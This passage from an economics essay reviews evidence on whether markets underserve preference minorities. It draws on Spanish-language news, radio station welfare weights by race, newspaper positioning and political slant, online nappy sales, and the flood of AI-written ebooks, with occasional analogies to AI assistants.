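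The Spanish-language news seems to have worked by being more relevant, since people did not watch more local news. In markets without it, 62% of Hispanic respondents watched local news in English. In markets with it, 41% watched in English and 26% in Spanish, so the share who watched any local news barely rose. Respondents in these markets also watched slightly fewer programmes each week. But the content differed greatly. During the 2004 campaign, 31% of election stories in Spanish discussed Latino issues, compared with 2.5% of those in English. Hispanic viewers who could follow English-language news already had access to it, but it left out much of what they needed.

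One check by Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel is less reassuring than they suggest. In a separate survey of registered Hispanic voters, those in markets with Spanish-language news did not report voting more often than those elsewhere. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel took this as a sign that broadcasters had not simply chosen places where Hispanic residents were already politically active. But if the news raises turnout, voters in these markets should have reported voting more often. The survey found only that people who watched more news in Spanish voted more in local elections.

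Velez and Newman's later study, *Tuning In, Not Turning Out* (2019), conflicts more directly with this finding. It compared people on either side of the boundaries where Spanish-language stations' signals end, in two states. Those with access had lower turnout and knew less about politics. Velez and Newman measured access to whole stations, so the two findings are compatible if local news encourages voting and the rest of the schedule distracts from it. A 2024 summary by ICPSR, a social science data archive, reports more favourable results from three surveys for the political attitudes of US-born Latinos, though people who choose Spanish-language media may already differ from those who don't. What a market supplies to a minority can evidently affect its politics as well as its entertainment, but the direction of the effect depends on what the product contains.

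### When fewer options amount to bias

A group can have fewer products without the market being biased against it. In the earlier example, where the majority had four products and the minority had one, the sign of bias was that the majority's fourth product added only 31 customers, while the minority's single product added 125 at the same cost.

In *Race and radio*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001) expected markets to leave out worthwhile but unprofitable stations more often when a minority is small. Berry and colleagues tested whether American radio favoured the majority, using 2005 listening data from 127 markets for black and white listeners and 83 for Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners.

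They first estimated how many people an additional station brings to radio. On average, a black-targeted station adds 317 black listeners and 216 white ones at any given moment. A white-targeted station adds 104 black listeners and 500 white ones.

Stations do not publish their costs, so Berry and colleagues inferred them from the entry condition. It implies that a station's costs are at most what it earns now and at least what it would earn if one more station opened. These two limits were within about 5% of each other on average. Berry and colleagues used the higher limit for minority stations and the lower one for the rest, which made it harder to find a bias against minorities. In one version of their estimates, a white-targeted station costs about $2.12 million a year and a black-targeted station about $1.49 million.

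The last step finds the welfare weights by treating the market as if a planner had designed it. Such a planner would keep adding stations of each type until the last one was only just worth its cost. Let *b* be the yearly value that the planner places on one more black listener, and *w* the value placed on one more white listener. Then

317 × *b* + 216 × *w* = $1,490,000

104 × *b* + 500 × *w* = $2,120,000

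Solving these equations gives about $2,100 for *b* and $3,800 for *w*. On these averages, the market in effect gives a white listener 1.8 times the weight of a black listener.

Berry and colleagues solved the equations separately for each market and then averaged the ratios, which gives somewhat larger numbers. Their results vary with whether they use population as an instrument when estimating how listeners respond to new stations, and whether they assume advertisers pay the same for every listener.

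| Population as instrument? | Advertising prices | White weight relative to black | Non-Hispanic weight relative to Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 1.93 | 1.49 |
| Yes | Equal | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| No | Lower for minorities | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| Yes | Lower for minorities | 2.36 | 1.90 |

Their main ratios, which Berry and colleagues kept in the version published in 2016, are 2 to 3 for white relative to black listeners and 1.5 to 2 for non-Hispanic relative to Hispanic listeners. These come mainly from the rows with lower prices for minorities. With equal prices and population as the instrument, neither ratio is statistically distinguishable from 1, the value that would mean no bias.

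### What advertisers paid for minority listeners

The size of the bias depends heavily on advertising prices, but Berry and colleagues had no prices for individual stations. They relied on a 2002 study by Philip Napoli, who found that minority-targeted stations earned about 25% less for an audience of the same size. Since these stations also have some white listeners, the gap per minority listener must be larger, and they set it at 35%.

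Lower prices raise the estimated bias because they imply lower costs. A station that stays open on less revenue must cost less to run. If black-targeted stations are cheap to run and each still brings in many new listeners, a planner who valued everyone equally would want more of them. The market doesn't supply more, so the implied weight on black listeners falls.

Part of the price gap may reflect what listeners could spend. In 1995, the median income was about $26,000 for black families and $43,000 for white ones, according to a study of advertising on minority stations that the FCC published. The study also noted that minority households spent more than average in some categories. But income cannot easily explain some of the practices reported to the FCC. James Winston, who represented black-owned broadcasters, testified that advertisers and agencies often told the people who bought their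 airtime to avoid urban-format stations altogether, instructions the industry called "no Urban dictates".

Minorities can lose out even when nobody is hostile to them, but when advertisers do avoid a group, fixed costs make the effect worse, because a station that loses a quarter of its revenue may not open at all. The equal-price rows in the table show what one would infer from the same stations if advertisers had always paid equal prices, not how radio would look without such avoidance.

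### Why Hispanic listeners fared better

Black and Hispanic listeners were both minorities with distinctive tastes, but the estimated bias was smaller for Hispanic listeners. Berry and colleagues attributed the difference to how much listeners inside and outside each minority used each other's stations. Hispanic listeners spent nearly half of their listening time on stations that did not broadcast in Spanish, while Black listeners spent only about a quarter of theirs on white-targeted stations. About 10% of white listening went to black-targeted stations, compared with under 1% of non-Hispanic listening that went to Spanish-language stations.

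When a minority also enjoys the majority's products, it gains each time the market adds one. A planner could then justify the product partly by its benefit to the minority, and so would not need to value the majority as highly. Likewise, if the majority enjoys the minority's products, a planner would not need to value the minority as highly to justify them. For example, if white listeners make up much of the new audience for a black-targeted station, the station's existence is weaker evidence that the market gives weight to black listeners.

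The weights depend heavily on how much each group listens to the other's stations. The weight for white listeners was about twice that for black listeners. But when Berry and colleagues recalculated the weights as if black and white listeners used each other's stations the way Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners do, with everything else the same, the weight for black listeners was about 30% higher than that for white listeners. A user who avoids killing insects but is otherwise content with a standard AI assistant is more like the Hispanic listeners, since improvements made for the majority help her too.

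All of these weights count only people who would otherwise have had the radio off, so they leave out the benefit of moving from a tolerable station to a favourite one. A black listener who puts up with soft rock because nothing else is on already counts as a listener, so a new station that she loves adds nothing to the total. If minority listeners spend more of their time on second choices than other listeners do, the method probably understates what they would gain from more stations.

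### Too many stations, and too few for some

Radio may already have had far too many stations, which complicates the case for adding more minority stations. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel (1996) studied 135 American markets and measured the business stealing that Mankiw and Whinston had described. In the version published in 1999, they estimated the resulting loss to stations and advertisers at 45% of the industry's revenue.

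That sum leaves out listeners, who pay nothing and so leave no record of what radio is worth to them. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the number of stations would be about right if additional programming was worth roughly three times as much to listeners as those listeners were worth to advertisers. In the 1996 version, advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening, so that hour would need to be worth about 14 cents to the listener, which doesn't seem impossible.

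The first model treated all local stations as equally good substitutes, which exaggerates waste if a gospel station and a rock station hardly compete. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015) allowed for differences between formats, using data from 163 markets in 2001. They still found about twice as many stations as would be best for stations and advertisers, compared with about four times as many under the older model. Minority formats also had an excess. The average market had 1.5 urban stations where 0.7 would have been best, and 1.3 Spanish-language stations where 0.6 would have been.

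This looks like the opposite of neglect, but the calculation is limited as evidence about minorities for two reasons. It again leaves out what listeners gain. And where a market had no station in some format, Berry and colleagues kept the number at zero, so their method could not detect a missing first station. The theory predicts that markets will neglect just this kind of listener, such as a Spanish speaker in a city with no Spanish-language radio.

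Berry and colleagues roughly compared listeners' losses with the savings from closing the surplus stations. Closing them would save stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year but reduce the radio audience by 6 million, so each lost listener would have to value radio at $299 a year to make the stations worth keeping. Basic satellite radio, which is a better product than broadcast radio, cost about $174 a year in 2013, so they thought listeners' losses were probably smaller than the savings.

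The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 6 million are the average number of people listening at any moment between six in the morning and midnight, so each represents 18 hours of listening a day. The $299 therefore comes to less than 5 cents an hour, while a satellite subscriber who listened for two hours a day would pay about 24 cents an hour. People would probably give up the hours they value least, so this difference doesn't show that the stations were worth keeping. But it remains unclear whether there were too many stations once the value to listeners is included.

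A radio market can have too many stations and still underserve minority listeners. In the 2005 estimates, the last white-targeted station costs about $3,500 a year for each listener it brings to radio, and the last black-targeted station about $2,800. Advertisers paid about $650 a year per listener, so neither station is worth its cost if the only benefit counted is what advertisers pay. Yet moving money from the white-targeted station to the black-targeted one would bring in more listeners. Across all their markets, Berry and colleagues found that a dollar spent on one more minority station attracted roughly 40% more new listeners than a dollar spent on one more majority station.

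Steiner proposed reducing duplication by putting several stations under one owner. A 1996 law made it possible to test this idea by setting off a wave of mergers in American radio. Berry and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that the mergers reduced the number of stations but increased the variety of programming. They also cite research by Andrew Sweeting, who found that after a merger, owners made their own stations' playlists less alike, so that the stations would not compete with each other, but made them more similar to those of rival stations.

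## Newspapers: one main product positioned for the majority

In the 1990s, an American city with two dozen radio stations usually had only one or two substantial daily newspapers. According to Anderson and Waldfogel, daily newspaper markets tend to support a single product, while radio markets often support several. Almost no dailies aimed specifically at black readers. Chicago had the *Defender* and New York had the *Daily Challenge*, but neither had more than 2% of its market's circulation. Black newspaper readers therefore benefited when the city's main paper came closer to what they wanted, whereas black radio listeners benefited from more stations aimed at them.

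George and Waldfogel (2003), in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, studied how this depends on who else lives in the city. Most of the figures below come from a version they circulated in 2000.

### Position and depth

George and Waldfogel describe a newspaper by two qualities. *Depth* is how much it covers, roughly measured by its page count. *Position* is which tastes it suits, such as a preference for news over sport or for staid over punchy prose.

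Suppose many sports fans move to a town and the local paper adds four pages of sport. A reader who buys the paper only for the news, and finds it adequate, loses nothing. She loses if the publisher cuts news to make room for the sport, and she may lose if the paper keeps every news story but adopts the punchier style that sports fans like. The extra pages add depth, whereas cutting news or changing the style shifts the paper's position.

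In their model, a reader gets

*d* − *α* × |*x* − *p*|

from a paper, where *d* is its depth, *p* is its position, *x* is the position she would like best and *α* is how much she minds a mismatch. She buys the paper if the result is above zero. Suppose styles run from 0 (punchy) to 10 (staid), *α* is 1, and the paper has a depth of 5 and a position of 7. A reader whose ideal is 9 gets 5 − 2 = 3, so she buys it. If the publisher moves the paper to 3, she gets 5 − 6 = −1 and stops. If the new readers also pay for more reporters and the depth rises to 8, she gets 2. She goes on buying the paper, but likes it less than the old one. Only a depth of 9 would fully make up for the move.

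In the simplest case, a town has one paper, and its publisher chooses the position that the median reader likes best. If tastes overlap, each additional minority reader moves the paper's position slightly towards the minority. But if 70% of readers want a position of 8, 30% want 2 and nobody wants anything in between, the paper stays at 8 until the minority becomes a majority. A minority therefore has the least influence when its tastes overlap least with the majority's.

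Readers who care a lot about a newspaper's position can't do much to influence it by paying more. About three quarters of the papers cost 50 cents, and advertisers supplied roughly 80% of newspapers' revenue.

### Why a bigger city gets a bigger paper

Fargo's metropolitan area had about 150,000 people and one daily paper. Chicago's had 8 million people and would have supported 53 papers if papers cost the same to produce everywhere. It had about five, by a count that gives small papers little weight, but they were much bigger than Fargo's. Fargo's paper averaged 28 pages and employed 20 reporters and editors, while Chicago's papers averaged 50 pages and 150 reporters and editors, weighted by circulation.

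The difference arises because publishers partly choose their fixed costs. A reporter's salary is a fixed cost, but whether she is worth hiring depends partly on the number of potential readers. Suppose a reporter costs $50,000 a year, her work persuades one resident in a thousand to buy the paper, and each new reader brings in $200. In Fargo she attracts 150 readers, who bring in $30,000, so the publisher doesn't hire her. In Chicago she attracts 8,000, who bring in $1.6 million. Economists call such costs *endogenous*, and John Sutton worked out how they affect markets. A new Chicago paper with a newsroom the size of Fargo's would have to compete with much better papers, so competing there costs more too.

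Across the markets George and Waldfogel studied, each additional million people is associated with about 9 more pages and 19 more reporters and editors per paper, at no higher price. Papers in the ten largest American markets, which had 38% of the population, won 133 of 224 Pulitzer Prizes over twenty years, excluding those for breaking news and photography. Sales per resident were also slightly higher in larger markets, by less than one copy per hundred residents for each additional million people.

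Market growth helps a preference minority less when fixed costs are endogenous. In the entry condition, a larger *n* helps the minority get its own product only if *F* doesn't rise with it. If *F* does rise, growth mostly improves existing products, and the minority benefits only to the extent that it likes them.

### How each group affected the other's reading

George and Waldfogel used newspaper sales from 1996 to 1998 in 11,763 zip codes across 269 metropolitan areas. They left out 15 areas with incomplete records, including New York and Los Angeles. As in the radio study, "white" means everyone who is not black.

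They first checked that black and white readers wanted different papers. Circulation records don't give the buyer's race, so they compared neighbourhoods in four cities where two major dailies competed. The table gives their estimates of the larger paper's share of the two papers' sales. It also gives the percentage of each paper's editorial staff who covered "soft" news (entertainment, lifestyle and sport).

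| Larger paper and rival | Larger paper's share, all-white area | Larger paper's share, all-black area | Soft-news staff, larger paper | Soft-news staff, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune, Sun-Times | 62% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Philadelphia Inquirer, Daily News | 83% | 30% | 39% | 44% |
| Boston Globe, Herald | 63% | 27% | 39% | 46% |
| Washington Post, Times | 92% | 82% | 30% | 40% |

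Some of this difference reflects income, education and age. Controlling for these reduces the gap from 46 points to 30 in Chicago, and from 36 to 13 in Boston, where the remaining gap could be due to chance. George and Waldfogel reply that the cause doesn't matter for their purpose, because a publisher who wants more readers responds to what people in the city like.

To estimate how many papers each group bought, they again relied on differences between neighbourhoods. If an all-white neighbourhood buys 20 copies per 100 residents and a half-black one buys 14, black residents must be buying about 8 per 100. This assumes that white residents buy at the same rate in both places, which may not be quite true. George and Waldfogel then estimated how each group's rate varied with the number of black and white people in the whole metropolitan area:

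| An additional 100,000 | Copies per 100 black residents | Copies per 100 white residents |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | +1.5 | No clear effect |
| White residents | −0.3 | +0.1 |

These figures come from the simplest of eight versions of the analysis. In the others, the gain from more black residents ranges from 1.1 to 2.4 copies, and the loss from more white residents ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. The gain is large given how few papers black residents bought. The estimates imply sales of about 7 copies per 100 black residents, compared with 22 per 100 white residents, in a market of average size and racial mix. George and Waldfogel suggest that papers offered black readers so little that even a small improvement made a big difference.

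The estimates also imply that in many cities, population growth that left the racial mix unchanged would make newspapers less appealing to black readers, even though papers in larger cities had more pages and reporters. Such growth adds black residents, who make the paper more appealing to other black readers, and white residents, who make it less so. The gain outweighs the loss only if more than about 18% of the newcomers are black, or up to 25% in other versions of the estimates. The average metropolitan area was 10% black, below either threshold. These thresholds are rough because they assume each effect is linear, and George and Waldfogel got erratic results when they tried to fit curves.

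The harm to black readers is also less certain than the benefit they got from each other. The evidence for it comes from comparing cities, which may differ in ways the analysis missed. Comparing neighbourhoods within the same city avoids that problem, and it confirms that having more residents of one group helped that group's readership more than the other's. But it can't show whether white residents reduced black readership or just did less for it than for white readership. The 2003 abstract reports the benefits within each group and a similar pattern for Hispanic and non-Hispanic readers. George and Waldfogel found no such pattern when they grouped people by education, income or age.

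If white residents did reduce black readership, newspapers differed from radio, where black listeners usually settled for another station if none was aimed at them. Only about a third of people bought a daily paper, and those who disliked it could turn to television, magazines or a weekly. A badly positioned product loses users when they have an easy alternative.

George and Waldfogel looked for the cause in the subjects newspapers assigned reporters to cover. In all four cities in the table, the paper that was relatively more popular in black neighbourhoods had more of its staff on soft news. Across the 269 areas, papers in cities with more black residents also had more soft-news staff, as one would expect if publishers were adjusting to their readers.

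But the adjustment was small. In a city where the black share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, the share of newspaper staff covering soft news was 1.6 points higher. At the average paper, which had 17 reporters and editors, that is about a quarter of one job. The evidence that black readers wanted more soft news comes from only four pairs of papers, which differed in many other ways. The subjects reporters cover are probably only a small part of a paper's position, which could also include its tone, its choice of stories and whose side it tends to take.

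### Political slant follows readers' politics

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, studied political slant, an aspect of position that is closer to values. They measured it in the news coverage of 429 American dailies in 2005, using 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper counts as more Republican if its news articles favour the phrases Republicans used. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often.

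Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a reader's enjoyment falls with the square of the distance between the paper's slant and the slant she prefers. A publisher who wants the most sales therefore keeps the paper close to the views of most of its likely readers. Moving it slightly towards a reader with rare views gains the publisher nothing if she still wouldn't buy it.

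Newspapers' slant followed their readers' politics. Where the Republican share of the 2004 presidential vote was 10 points higher, slant was more Republican by over a third of a standard deviation. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while ownership explained about 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 20% probably understates readers' influence, because the measure of slant is noisy. If it is as noisy for newspapers as it is for members of Congress, 63% of the measured variation is noise, and readers' politics explain about half of the rest.

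To test whether newspapers shaped their readers' politics instead, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from how often its residents attended church between 1972 and 1998, which newspaper slant probably didn't affect much. The relationship between politics and slant was about as strong. It also held among papers with the same owner, so it wasn't just that conservative owners bought papers in conservative places.

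Local journalists could produce the same pattern if they wrote what they believed and shared their neighbours' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue against this explanation indirectly. They estimate that a paper one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit, though this figure is imprecise. Reporters' and editors' salaries came to about 10% of variable profit, and journalists often move between regions. A publisher could therefore afford to pay considerably more for journalists willing to write what readers wanted.

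A Republican in a strongly Democratic city could thus have a local paper that used Democrats' political language, even if its owner had no political aims. In a Republican city, the same owner would probably have published a paper she liked better.

An assistant with one default behaviour is like the only newspaper in such a city. Improvements to its general abilities can help everyone, while its position on a contested question suits some users better than others. But an assistant can change its position for one user without changing it for the rest, at least if that user asks. It also competes with other assistants for the same users, whereas few newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study had a rival in the same city.

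### When a second paper opens

Competing newspapers were much more common in 1924, and most were or had been openly affiliated with the Republican or Democratic party. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) used records from that year to study whether competition gave readers a choice of political views. Of 1,910 small and medium-sized cities, 950 had at least one daily with a party affiliation, and 338 had more than one. In 54% of those 338, readers could choose between a Republican and a Democratic paper.

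A publisher opening a second paper in a Republican city that already had a Republican paper faced conflicting incentives. Most readers wanted a Republican paper, but the existing one already served them. At first glance, the first paper's affiliation seemed to make little difference to the second's. The second paper was Republican 48% of the time when the first was Democratic and 51% of the time when the first was Republican.

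But cities whose first paper was Republican also tended to have more Republican readers, which could hide the effect of competition. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore paired each city with one of similar size in the same state, at least 100 kilometres away, where its papers hardly circulated. The second paper in the *other* city was Republican 31% of the time if a city's first paper was Democratic, and 64% of the time if it was Republican. Local politics evidently pushed second papers strongly towards the majority's party, and competition offset most of that effect. The researchers estimated that, in cities that voted alike, having a Republican rival rather than a Democratic one made a new paper 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican.

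They then built a model of readers, advertisers and publishers, and used it to simulate what would happen under different conditions. The first three rows of this table have the same number of newspapers, while the last lets a single owner decide how many to open:

| Scenario | Cities with papers from both parties |
|---|---|
| Publishers compete, as in 1924 | 143 |
| Each publisher ignores rivals when choosing a party | 68 |
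| Each publisher chooses as if readers were evenly split | 211 |
| One owner controls all the papers in each city | 62 |

Competition doubled the number of cities with papers from both parties, but publishers' incentive to follow the local majority reduced that number by about as much.

Steiner's argument for monopoly could apply to newspapers too. George (2001), in *What's Fit To Print*, points out that mergers may increase variety, because a single owner has a reason to make its papers differ. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, a single owner did have this incentive but opened fewer papers, so the number of cities with more than one paper fell from 256 to 126. That fall accounts for most of the loss of diversity.

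The model also suggests that the market produced too few newspapers. A planner maximizing the total benefit to readers, publishers and advertisers, with no extra weight on political diversity, would have supplied papers from both parties in 1,370 cities. Berry and Waldfogel, by contrast, found that radio had too many stations, at least before counting the benefit to listeners. Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the difference partly to households that read more than one paper, since a new paper then takes less business from existing ones. Models like theirs tend to exaggerate the value of variety, but the estimated gains were still large when the researchers strictly limited the number of papers per city.

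Much of this evidence concerns large political minorities. The study distinguishes only two political positions, so a city with a Republican and a Democratic paper counts as diverse even if it has no paper for socialists. When the planner had to keep the existing number of papers, the market's failure to offer both parties' papers mattered most in cities where the two parties were about equally strong.

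## Books, music and online sales: what wider markets and cheaper production changed

A socialist in 1924 whose city had only a Republican and a Democratic paper might still have read a socialist one that came by post. That paper needed enough socialists in the whole country, however few lived in any one city. Since the 1990s the internet has made it easier to sell to scattered people, which raises *n* in the entry condition, and has made production cheaper, which lowers *F*.

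Waldfogel expected in 1999 that wider markets would help people with rare tastes. Trade had always pooled buyers of goods that travel well, but restaurant meals, live performances and radio signals did not travel far, so people who wanted a particular kind had to move closer to others who wanted it too. Orthodox Jews, for example, gain from living near one another because they need ten men for communal prayer and must walk to synagogue on the Sabbath. Satellites would carry radio much farther. A company called CD Radio was planning to broadcast 100 channels to the whole United States, including one for "Rock en Español", so a fan in Fargo would no longer need other fans nearby.

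CD Radio launched as Sirius and merged with XM, its only satellite rival, in 2008. But pooling customers across places only works for the part of a product that is the same everywhere. A Spanish speaker in Fargo can get rock music by satellite, but local news in Spanish still depends on enough of her neighbours wanting it too.

### Do isolated people use the wider market?

If the internet makes up for living among people with different tastes, the most isolated people should use it most. Todd Sinai and Waldfogel found some evidence of this in 2004. Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to be online, but the gap was smaller where black people made up a smaller share of the local population. But they also found that larger cities had more local material online, which drew people onto the internet. So the internet partly replaced the advantages of a big city and partly added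 to them.

Shopping gives a cleaner test because the product can be identical everywhere. Friedman used the colour of a tie as his example of market freedom. An interview on CBS News uses ties to make the opposite point, that a tie maker may decide to make only blue ties, and then anyone who wants another colour can't get one. The interview then describes two neighbourhoods that each have 100 people with young children. If most of the other residents in one are old, its shops will give less space to nappies, and its parents will buy more of them online.

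Choi and Bell, in *Preference Minorities and the Internet*, tested this with sales records from Diapers.com, then the leading American online retailer of nappies. Among places with the same number of target customers, online sales were more than 50% higher where those customers were isolated. The effect was stronger for niche brands than for popular ones, as you would expect if local shops drop the niche brands first. Isolated customers were also less sensitive to price, because shopping locally was more trouble for them. That benefits the seller, and it means the market can reach a preference minority but still offer them a worse deal than people with plenty of shops nearby.

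Parents of babies are a preference minority only in the sense that their neighbours don't buy nappies. They know what they want and that it exists. News is a harder case, and there the results are less encouraging. George and Peukert (2013), in *Social Networks and the Demand for News*, a preliminary draft, followed the web browsing of 39,102 black and white households in 322 metropolitan areas during 2011. They counted a news site as local if most of its visits came from the household's own area. Anyone could read the other sites from anywhere, at no extra cost, so the number of like-minded neighbours shouldn't have affected how much people read them. But it did:

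| An additional million | Black households, local sites | Black households, other sites | White households, local sites | White households, other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | +9% | +20% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| White residents | −2% | No clear effect | +4% | +4% |

These are approximate changes in monthly visits, after controlling for household size, income and age. An increase of a million black residents is again unrealistically large. An increase of one standard deviation, or 220,000 black residents, goes with about 4% more visits by black households to non-local sites.

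Fixed costs can't explain the effect in the second column, since a national news site offers the same articles in Atlanta and in Fargo. George and Peukert suggest that people read more news when they have more friends who discuss it with them or send them links. In areas with more black residents, black households also visited social media more. However, controlling for these visits removes only about a fifth of the effect on non-local news (assuming that two column labels in their draft are swapped, as the other figures suggest). Visits are a crude measure of friendships, so this may understate the role of friendships. Black households in cities with large black populations may also differ from those elsewhere in ways that the controls missed, such as education.

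If George and Peukert are right, making a product available everywhere solves only part of the problem. Someone with rare tastes may not hear about it, or may enjoy it less without others to share it with. George and Peukert point out that policies to increase supply would then achieve less.

### When a national product takes readers from a local one

Pooling can also harm people who stay with the local product. During the 1990s the *New York Times* expanded its national distribution, going first to areas with many college graduates. George and Waldfogel (2006) found that local papers lost educated readers as the *Times* gained them. The local papers responded by shifting coverage from national to local news.

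A graduate in a small city who had been putting up with thin foreign coverage was clearly better off with the *Times*. Readers who cared mostly about the city council may also have gained, since their paper moved closer to their tastes. Readers who liked the old mixture and did not want to pay for a second newspaper were worse off. They were like the people who still preferred apples after the banana seller opened, except that their paper changed instead of closing.

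This could happen with AI assistants if people with unusual values moved to specialised ones. Companies that make general assistants would then have less reason to accommodate the remaining users with similar values.

### Why more attempts can find better products

The simplest benefit of cheaper production is that a product needs fewer buyers. In a 2018 study of digital music, Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel pointed to another benefit, which arises because nobody knows in advance which songs people will like.

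Suppose a record label can afford to release 100 of 300 albums, and 30 of the 300 would be hits. If the label could predict hits perfectly, it would release all 30. Cheaper production would then let it release the other 200, but none would be hits. If the label couldn't predict hits at all, the first 100 albums would contain about 10, and releasing the rest would add about 20 more. Real labels are somewhere in between, so lower costs should bring out some widely loved music that labels would have turned down. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) summarises evidence that digitization expanded the variety of music and may have raised its quality in this way.

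Books changed in a similar way after Amazon introduced the Kindle e-reader in 2007 and let writers publish on it without a publisher's approval. Many books first published this way became bestsellers, which shows that publishers had been missing work that many people wanted.

Publishers are probably even worse at judging books for preference minorities, because an editor who doesn't share a taste is less able to predict what will please the people who do. But the evidence from bestsellers doesn't test this.

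### Obscure titles and hits

Economists and business writers have disagreed about what customers do with this variety. Some emphasize the "long tail", a phrase that the journalist Chris Anderson popularized in 2004. Each obscure title adds little to a shop's total value, but an online shop can stock so many that the small gains add up. But Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School argued in 2008 that online sales of music and films remained concentrated on hits.

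*Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, by Quan and Williams, gives a different reason to doubt earlier estimates of the long tail's value. Those estimates relied on national sales figures, which hide differences between places. Quan and Williams used data on millions of shoe sales from a large online retailer, broken down by location. A boot that sells poorly nationwide may sell well in one snowy town, where shops probably stock it already. Counting that boot as available only through the internet would exaggerate the gain from online retail. But this correction matters least for people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', since local shops would not have stocked what they wanted.

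Readers' attention is concentrated on a small share of books. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel measured the readership of about 333,000 ebooks by their number of customer ratings. The sample represents the ten million ebooks that Amazon released between 2020 and 2025. Books in the top tenth for their category and month averaged 1,013 ratings, compared with 75 for the second tenth and 24 for the third. The top tenth received about 90% of all ratings.

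But a preference minority needs a few suitable books to exist, however many copies a popular romance sells, so the share of sales that goes to hits doesn't show whether that minority is neglected. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the median book ranked 1,000th in its category and month reaches about 57 buyers or borrowers in five years. If the writer keeps $3 a copy, that is $171, which is too little to live on but more than covers a book that cost $50 to produce. Such a book needs only 17 readers to break even.

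However, a book can have few readers without being meant for people with rare tastes. Most obscure thrillers are probably aimed at the same readers as the famous ones and have failed to attract them. Sales of obscure titles could therefore grow a great deal without helping people with rare tastes.

### What happened when AI made books cheap

Language models have since cut the cost of writing a book much further, so publishing is a useful test of what happens when *F* falls close to zero. Amazon released around 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025.

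In the May 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through software that detects AI writing. They found almost no AI writing in books released before 2023. The share of new books containing it rose to 30% during 2023, to 45% during 2024 and past 60% during 2025. These shares are close to those expected if AI accounted for all the growth in releases.

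The books with AI text were less popular, with an expected 61% fewer ratings than other books after six years on sale, allowing for category and release date. Most of this gap comes from which authors use AI. Over 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors, and among established authors the less successful were more likely to use it. Between books by the same author with and without AI text, the gap was a little over a third as large. It also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved.

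The average quality of new books can fall while the number of good ones rises. If 100 of 1,000 new books are worth reading, and a year later 150 of 3,000 are, the average has fallen but readers have 50 more good books to choose from. This is roughly what happened outside the top 200 releases in each category and month. The top 200 were no better than before, but below them the book at a given rank was better than earlier books at that rank, especially in categories that had grown faster. Beyond rank 600, the book at a given rank had about 12% more ratings in a category with 10% more releases.

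In January, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By May, they put the gain at about 7% for 2025, up from less than 1% for 2023. The earlier estimate compared all books released in 2020–2022 with all those released in 2023–2025, and assumed that the number of books would permanently double or triple. The later one is based on how much less readers would have gained from each year's new books without those in which the software detected AI. This measures AI's contribution more directly, though the result for 2025 ranges from 3% to 10% under other assumptions about how readily readers swap one book for another. In the abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) say only that the gain was modest.

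### Did other writers lose?

Cheap AI books could crowd out other books, as cheap bananas crowded out apples. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign of this up to the end of 2025. In eight narrow categories for which they collected every book, authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards than they had before. Across all categories, the number and popularity of books without AI text stayed about the same.

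Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction, for AI-generated text and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. Books with more than a quarter of their text from AI made up 20% of the sample but earned 11% of the revenue up to 90 days after release. These books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few sold very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000.

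Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures are less dramatic than they sound because the sample has no books from before 2023, so both start close to zero and would have grown quickly in any case. The growing stock of older books also lowers average revenue per book, since most books sell best when they are new.

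A better comparison uses the same launch period for every book. On that basis, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 books than for 2023 books in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven. In the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest, it rose by 35%. This pattern fits the idea that AI books are taking readers from other books. But the number of novels without AI may also have grown, and a comparison of eight genres can't separate the two explanations.

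The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An author can publish more books while earning less from each, at least for a while. The studies also cover different markets. Novels bought by people who read several a month, often through Amazon's subscription service, are easier to replace than a history of Peru. Pictures may be even easier to replace. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large online marketplace for stock images and found that AI images crowded out non-AI images, but the quality and variety of the images on sale rose.

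### Did small audiences gain?

None of this work directly tests whether people with rare tastes are better served. The estimates of consumer surplus can't show it, because they treat each book as having one average level of appeal, with individual readers differing from that average at random. A 7% gain could come from a neglected group getting books it loved, or from thriller readers getting slightly more thrillers.

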